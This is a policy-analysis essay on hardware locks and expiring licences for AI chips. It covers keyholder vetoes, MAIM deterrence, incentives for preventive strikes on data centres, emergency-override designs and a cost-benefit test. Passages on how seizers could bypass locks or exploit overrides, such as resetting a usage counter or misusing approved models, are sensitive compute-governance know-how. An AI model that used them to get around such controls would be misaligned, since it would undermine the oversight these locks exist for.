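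### When a licence is about to expire

In July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil stock would last two years, or 18 months in a war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly because its navy would only get weaker if it waited.

An expiring licence could put a government in a similar position, and the government would have to act before the expiry date. If each update lasts 90 days and bypassing the locks takes 60, it has to start by day 30 to keep its chips running without a break. So a government that only expects a refusal in two months may start breaking the locks now.

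A keyholder might also refuse to sign to win concessions. Suppose a refusal stops everyone's chips, and each idle chip costs its owner $2 an hour (an invented figure). A state with ten million chips would lose $480 million a day, while a state with one million would lose $48 million. The state with fewer chips can hold out longer, so it might demand technology or money that it couldn't otherwise get.

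The flexHEG proposal to let a majority of keyholders extend the licence limits this kind of pressure but doesn't remove it. Aarne and Petrie point out that if three states hold the keys, any two can still make demands of the third. Letting a single keyholder extend the licence would prevent that but make cheating easier. A state could agree to stricter rules for everyone, then secretly extend the old rules in some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that a state couldn't approve two conflicting sets of rules, but they leave the details to later research.

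They also report an argument for the veto, that it could force a leading state to share the benefits of AI or develop it more safely. To limit the damage, the veto might cover only chips used for AI research. When a licence expired, other chips would fall back to a "baseline ruleset" that still allowed small computations and some approved models. This fallback would keep hospitals and banks working, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. It would also leave anyone who carried out a seizure with some working AI.

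The comparison with Japan is limited because a new signature restarts the chips almost at once, whereas Japan couldn't easily replace the oil it was burning. Two governments can therefore settle a dispute on the last day, or even after the chips have stopped, without lasting harm. But this is reassuring only if the government that needs the signature believes it will get one after making a reasonable concession.

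### When outsiders have only weeks to attack

Data centres are already military targets. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but didn't carry out the threat.

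Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has discussed what the United States might do if China were about to develop AI that matches human intelligence. He would try sabotage and cyberattacks first, and calls missiles and bombs the last and most dangerous option. The headline of TechRadar's article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, is more aggressive than the passages the article quotes.

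A lock tells outsiders that an attack will be most useful before a certain date. Whether they wait depends on what they risk by waiting. Suppose they could attack at any time and would certainly succeed. Waiting one more day is worthwhile if

r × K > h × (L − K).

On a given day, the seizer has a chance r of backing down and a chance h of completing the bypass. Outsiders lose K if they attack and L if the bypass succeeds. If K is 4, L is 10 and r is 1%, outsiders should wait as long as h is below about 0.7%.

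Suppose two locks both hold for 60 days on average. The first always holds for exactly 60 days, so outsiders can safely wait until day 59, and there is a 45% chance that the seizer will have backed down by then. The second has about a 1.7% chance of failing each day, so outsiders should attack immediately.

Uncertainty about how long it would take to bypass the locks might discourage a planner from sending in troops, but once he has sent them, the same uncertainty gives other states a reason to bomb early. A guaranteed minimum delay of 30 days could therefore calm a crisis more than a delay that is longer on average but has some chance of lasting only five days.

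The seizer can work this out too. It might move air defences to the site or start removing chips, and outsiders would then expect to lose their chance sooner. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side moves early because it expects the other to.

But removing the lock wouldn't give outsiders more time. They would have to either accept the seizure or attack before it happened, on the suspicion that it was coming. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI or to deny them to a rival. A state with no other way to delay its rival has a stronger reason to attack.

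### Locks that hold back only the honest

Suppose one state secretly bypasses the locks on its chips and starts using them without restriction, and other states discover this ten days later. If the agreement relied on verification alone, the other states could lift their own restrictions at once, so the violator would have a ten-day lead. If their chips had the same locks and they needed 60 days to get past them, the lead would be 70 days. With AI time horizons doubling every 89 days, a 70-day lead would give the violator a 73% longer horizon, compared with 8% for a ten-day lead.

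Because of this asymmetry, Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable, as long as verification is enough to control the risks. Rivals whose chips stayed locked because the violator refused to sign new rules might turn to "drastic, destabilizing actions", such as an attack. Some states might refuse to join for fear of ending up in that position.

Verification alone is also dangerous, because every state would keep a large stock of unrestricted chips, and one violation could start a very fast race to use methods that the agreement had forbidden. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes cooperation more attractive, so this danger could help hold the agreement together. But the agreement could still fail if a government miscalculated or believed a false alarm.

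Their exception, a violation that could succeed before others respond, seems unlikely if detection is nearly immediate, because the violator would have only hours. But in the example above, detection takes ten days. A verification-only agreement with inspections that slow is safe only if no state could do anything decisive in ten days, which is a much stronger assumption than that no state could do so in hours.

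A faction that seizes power at home is less of a problem. Courts and loyal soldiers can act without unlocking any chips, so a longer bypass time gives the faction no lead over them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers are already approaching a stand-off based on the threat of attacks like these. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to disable its project, first by covert sabotage and eventually perhaps with missiles. They propose making the stand-off safer by placing data centres far from cities, opening them to some scrutiny and announcing how retaliation would escalate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks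 and Khoja defend MAIM, arguing that threatened states would want to sabotage their rivals anyway and that these measures could turn that impulse into deterrence.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis compares MAIM with seven conditions for successful deterrence. He thinks its main weakness is the red line, the point at which rivals would attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replies that such research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that AI's share of research will grow gradually, with no obvious moment to act. The plan is also circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

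Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he knows of, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

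Other critics make related objections:

- Observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).
- Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a state that had fallen behind in AI could probably still protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. It would then have less reason to attack.
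- If AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

Locks could deal with some of these problems. An expired licence or a locked-out inspector is a clearer red line than progress in research, and Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at the making of chips or their concentration in data centres. Keyholders could also stop the chips by withholding signatures, without hackers or missiles. Aarne and Petrie describe such a mutual veto as a less explosive variant of MAIM. They don't expect states to use it often, but it would give lagging states a way to make leading ones slow down or share technology. Once a state had bypassed the locks, though, its rivals would again have to resort to sabotage and bombs.

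A later proposal, posted on an online forum in 2026, would extend MAIM to many countries. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips in a few remote sites, and a minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could switch them off remotely. Like the other locks, the switch would be more reliable as an expiring licence than as an "off" command. With 20 members, six would have to be able to stop the chips by refusing to renew the licence, so each renewal would need 15 signatures.

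The low threshold would stop a group of powerful states from protecting a dangerous project, but it would let any six members hold everyone's chips hostage. Individual states could still bomb a site as a last resort. The author wants them to leave their exact thresholds for doing so ambiguous, so that no government has to attack just to keep its word. Abecassis's seven conditions, by contrast, include clear communication of the red line. The author is also unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

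### When more warning calms a crisis

In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that rivals could make war less likely by choosing weapons that give no advantage to the side that strikes first. A president whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground has perhaps half an hour to decide whether a warning is real. If some of the missiles are on submarines that an enemy can't find, the president can wait, because the country could still retaliate after an attack. The enemy then has less to gain from a surprise attack and less reason to fear one.

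A lock could have a similar effect. In the earlier calculation, two independent alarms in the same week meant only a 6% chance of a real bypass. A frightened government might act on that 6% if a seized data centre could produce a decisive weapon within days, but with 60 days it could send inspectors first.

The comparison with submarines works only if governments that wait can still act later. Submarines preserve the ability to retaliate for as long as they stay hidden, but a lock offers no protection after day 60. If outsiders can respond only by bombing the data centre before then, they still face a deadline, and the lock delays a panic without preventing it.

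Outsiders can be more patient if they could tolerate a successful bypass. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Such preparations would lower L in the attack calculation. If L fell from 10 to 6, outsiders facing the unpredictable lock would have a reason to wait, because they would lose more by attacking than they would save.

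Doing without locks has dangers too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### Which designs favour patience

| Design choice | Gives governments a reason to wait | Gives them a reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Major states install locks together, in small stages | One state goes first, or one update locks everything |
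| Renewal | A majority can extend the current licence | One keyholder can stop everyone's chips |
| Bypass times | About the same for every state | Days for the chip maker, months for everyone else |
| Strength of the lock | A dependable minimum delay | A long average with some chance of very fast failure |
| After a breach | The other states can free their own chips | They still need the violator's signature |

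Installing the locks at the same time would help because no state would have to restrict its chips before its rivals did. The states could check each stage before starting the next, and stop if one fell behind. They would also need to count unlocked chips, since a state that kept a large hidden stock of them would gain from everyone else's compliance.

Equal bypass times would be harder to arrange. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. Alternatively, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs differed. A flaw planted by one bloc would then be much less useful, though the device would still need an enclosure that both trusted. In their illustration, the duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5%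 to 10% of the device's cost. Neither design would guarantee equal bypass times, because one bloc might have better engineers.

Freeing the other states' chips after a breach would cut the violator's lead from 70 days to little more than ten. But if the accused state had no say in the decision, two of the three keyholders could invent a violation to release themselves from the agreement. Requiring inspectors to confirm the breach would make this harder, but a real violator's lead would grow while they investigated.

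Some of the choices that calm relations between states would also help a faction at home. For example, if two of three keyholders could extend a data centre's operation, a president who had seized it could keep it running with the help of one friendly government.

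## What does delay cost when the urgent use is legitimate?

A government may have a legitimate reason to need chips urgently, such as a cyberattack on its hospitals or an invasion by a neighbour. A lock that delays someone trying to seize the chips could also delay this government until enough keyholders consent. Designers can add an emergency override that lets someone use governed chips without the normal consent, but someone trying to seize the chips can claim an emergency just as easily.

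### When do hours matter?

The lock causes no delay while a valid licence covers the work. A government needs a new signature only if its licence has run out, the rules forbid what it wants to do, or it wants to use unlicensed chips.

Cyberattacks leave the least time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they break into to another on the same network. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, and CrowdStrike thinks AI is part of the reason. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports that in one break-in, the attackers began copying data after four minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its average isn't limited to criminals who used AI. Still, a group of foreign keyholders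 is unlikely to investigate and sign within 29 minutes, so the defenders' AI has to be running on licensed chips before the attack starts. Extra chips might help over the following days, such as by searching a country's software for the flaw the attackers used.

In an epidemic, a day's delay can matter because cases grow exponentially. If they double every three days, acting one day late means about 26% more cases at every later date. But computing is often not the slowest part of the response. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, then spent most of the year testing and manufacturing it. Licensed chips would probably be enough to run existing models. Training a large new biological model might need special approval, but a day's wait adds little if the training takes weeks.

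Military emergencies are the strongest case against delay. An attack might destroy licensed chips or cut the links to the keyholders until the licences lapse. A state might also need to retrain its drones quickly because the enemy has learned to jam them. The problem is worse if the attacker holds a key, because under an all-of-n rule it could stop its victim's chips just by not signing. But a military emergency is also easy for someone trying to seize power to invent, because much of the evidence would be secret.

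### Five ways to build an override

Suppose again that a government holds one of five keys, that three signatures are required, and that the lock would keep anyone who seized the compute from using it for 53 days.

In an emergency, a smaller quorum would require two signatures instead of three, the government's and one other keyholder's. The signed licence would record who consented. A seizer would then need one accomplice instead of two. Suppose each of the other four keyholders has a 60% chance of signing an honest request within an hour and a 10% chance of giving in to a seizer. The smaller quorum would raise an honest government's chance of success within the hour from 82% to 97%, but a seizer's from 5% to 34%. Paying for staff who can sign at any hour would be better. If that raised each keyholder's chance of signing an honest request to 95%, a government still requiring three signatures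 would get them more than 99.9% of the time, and the seizer's chance would stay at 5%.

An emergency override could allow use first and review afterwards. A designated official declares an emergency, the chips start at once, and the keyholders examine the logs later. A doctor who misuses this kind of override still answers to the hospital, but someone who succeeds in seizing power can choose who reviews the logs. The keyholders therefore need to be able to stop the chips during the emergency. Since the owner could block a "stop" command, the chips' permission to run should lapse unless the keyholders renew it. A copy of the log also has to be sent off-site. The chips could be built not to start until an outside registry confirms receipt, which would alert the keyholders on the first day, but then the override would fail if an attack cut the network.

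With a **time-limited unlock**, the keyholders sign a one-time permission in advance, valid for perhaps 48 hours. One official can trigger it, and the chip records that it has been used. After 48 hours, only a normal quorum can restart the chip. A seizer who got hold of the permission would lose 51 days of use instead of 53. As designed, Petrie's off-switch couldn't accept such a permission, because each licence must match a random number the chip has just generated. The chip would need a separate counter that keeps its value through power cuts, and anyone who learned to reset that counter could get unlimited 48-hour unlocks.

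A capped reserve would let a national cyber defence agency, for example, keep 2,000 chips that need no renewal. Nobody has to trigger the reserve before using it, so the only record of its use is in the agency's logs and power meter readings. Someone trying to seize control would take that building first. Putting the reserve under a different command from the main data centre would make this harder.

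**A permanent floor.** The flexHEG baseline ruleset would always allow some uses, even after a licence had expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of use it might allow:

- Any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. The devices would check the size of the group and limit how fast data could leave it, so that an owner couldn't join many small groups into a large one.
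- Specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model running with its safeguards, or a common simulation.

If the authorities approved enough popular models, most chips that only run finished AI could work without an operating licence, which owners would need only to develop something new. This would cover many of the urgent uses above without anyone declaring an emergency, and the list of approved workloads would be the main record. But it is hard to change what chips can run without a licence, because an owner who liked a loophole could refuse the update that closed it. People might also discover years later that an approved model was dangerous. A seizer could use a model approved for finding criminals in police footage to find protesters.

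The table shows how much computing each override would give someone who seized 100,000 chips, over the 53 days when they would otherwise sit idle:

| Override | Computing gained |
|---|---|
| Smaller quorum, with one accomplice | 5.3 million chip-days |
| Use first, with a review after three days | 300,000 chip-days |
| One 48-hour unlock | 200,000 chip-days |
| Reserve of 2,000 chips | 106,000 chip-days |
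| Permanent floor | Up to 5.3 million chip-days, for permitted uses only |

The large training run in the earlier example needed 9 million chip-days, so the three middle designs would barely help a seizer train a new model. But the reserve is more dangerous than it looks in the table if the seizer wants to run a finished model. It gives them 2,000 chips on each of those days, and 1,000 chips could run thousands of agents.

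### How hospitals use their overrides

Hospitals have long experience with allowing use first and reviewing it afterwards, which they call "break-the-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how a clinician can override the normal limits on a patient's record in a true emergency, but has to give a reason, and the system logs the access for later review.

Many of these override accesses aren't emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which around 45% of the system's users had used an override, together opening about half of 100,000 patient records. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) reports, from one hospital's logs, that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception.

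Emergency access is much rarer in Australia's national health record system. The national auditor, ANAO, counted 205 emergency accesses in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. This is probably due in large part to the normal rules, which open records by default to the organisations treating a patient. Only about one patient in a thousand had set an access code. Staff use overrides when the normal rules keep blocking routine work, so generous routine licences for governed chips would help keep emergency requests rare. Even in Australia, about 92% of the emergency accesses opened records that had no restrictions to override.

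The reviews are weaker still. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, from Australia's privacy regulator, covers 300 clinics and pharmacies that, according to the official logs, had used the override in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said they hadn't used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The survey didn't include hospitals, which may do better. The Australian Digital Health Agency ends each emergency access after five days at most, a limit that doesn't depend on anybody's diligence.

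Denmark has a better way of reviewing access. If a doctor who isn't treating a patient opens that patient's record, the patient gets a letter, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*. Auditors also check a random sample of the logs and find a few cases of abuse each year. The letter goes to the person with the most reason to complain, and for governed chips the notice should likewise go to the keyholders with the most to fear from a seizure, not only to the data centre's managers.

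As with false alarms, frequent use would make the override useless as a warning. If governments triggered it 50 times a year and a real seizure came once a century, only one use in 5,000 would be a seizure. With two uses a year, about one in 200 would be, and keyholders could investigate every use thoroughly.

### Emergency powers in constitutions

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain an override of their own, the state of emergency, which usually suspends some rights and gives the executive more power. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt trace who controls it:

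| Share of constitutions in which | Earlier | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Another body has to approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The emergency has a time limit, and only the legislature can extend it | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| The executive can't dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

Most countries let one person declare a state of emergency, and only about a third both set a fixed end date and require a vote on any extension. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension should need a larger majority in parliament than the last. With five keyholders, an override might similarly need one signature for the first 48 hours, three for the next two weeks and four after that. Using the figures above, a seizer with one key would have a 5% chance of reaching the second stage and a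 0.4% chance of reaching the third. But a country at war with one of the keyholders would lose its chips when the second stage ended if any other keyholder backed out.

Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, clearly abused an emergency. When a hurricane struck early in his rule, he declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and used the disaster to tighten his hold on the country. He stayed in power until his assassination in 1961.

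South Korea's limits on martial law held in 2024 because its constitution requires the president to lift it when a majority of the National Assembly demands it. But the legislators had to get into the building to vote, whereas an automatic end date takes effect without a vote. In republican Rome, a dictator's powers expired after six months, and dictators mostly respected this until Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no time limit. A ruler who commands the army can ignore an end date in a constitution, but if a lock on the chips enforces the date, he would have to bypass the lock.

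It isn't clear that stronger emergency powers save lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the extra powers it gives the executive, and a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 8% more deaths. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But they found no significant difference in deaths between years when a government had declared an emergency and years when it hadn't, so the powers themselves may not have caused the extra deaths. They also report that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, although in their main results the estimates for both rights indices are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

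Strict approval rules aren't always obeyed either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, and found that declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Some governments may have skipped a step they found too slow, and operators of governed chips might look for a way around an override that was too hard to use.

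### A test for whether the lock pays

The lock is worth having, on this narrow test, if

q × s × L > n × h × c.

On the left, q is the yearly chance that someone attempts a seizure, s is how much the lock reduces the attempt's chance of success, and L is the loss if it succeeds. On the right, n is the number of genuine emergencies each year that need a new signature, h is the hours lost in each, and c is the cost per hour.

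Suppose q is 1%, L is $1 trillion, and s is 0.26, as in the running example when responders who arrive in time win half the time. The lock is then worth $2.6 billion a year. With two emergencies a year, 24 hours lost in each and a cost of $10 million an hour, it costs $480 million. All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes easily:

| What changes | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Does the lock pay? |
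|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.6 billion | $0.48 billion | Yes |
| q is 0.1% | $0.26 billion | $0.48 billion | No |
| L is $10 billion | $0.026 billion | $0.48 billion | No |
| c is $100 million | $2.6 billion | $4.8 billion | No |
| c is $100 million, with a 48-hour unlock | $2.4 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| c is $100 million, with a smaller quorum | $1.7 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |

The last two rows assume that an override cuts the wait to one hour. The 48-hour unlock lowers s slightly, to 0.24. The smaller quorum lowers it to 0.17, because a seizer has a 34% chance of finding an accomplice.

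A tenfold change in any input has the same effect on its side of the test, so the sign depends mostly on the inputs nobody knows to within a factor of ten, which are q, L and c. Keyholders could measure h in drills and would learn n within a few years. They could test the locks, but s also depends on whether the responders would win.

Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, which puts q at a little over 1% per country per year if there were about 150 countries on average. But self-coups happen mostly in autocracies, and nobody knows how much a large data centre would add to the temptation to attempt one. The range for L is even wider. Someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent might put L at $100 trillion, and the lock would then be worth having in every row where L isn't fixed at $10 billion. Someone who expects officials to remove the seizer within weeks might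 think $10 billion is too high.

The test also gives every hour of delay the same weight. In a cyberattack that spreads in 29 minutes, most of the damage may happen within the first hour, so cutting the wait from 24 hours to one would prevent very little of it. Only a reserve, a permanent floor or a licence that is already valid would help.

The test omits the price of the hardware, concessions to keyholders who refuse to sign, and any seizure that the lock provokes. The country that owns the chips would also bear most of the harm from the lost hours, while much of the protection would go to its neighbours and to citizens who distrust their own leaders. A government might therefore reject a lock that passes the test easily.
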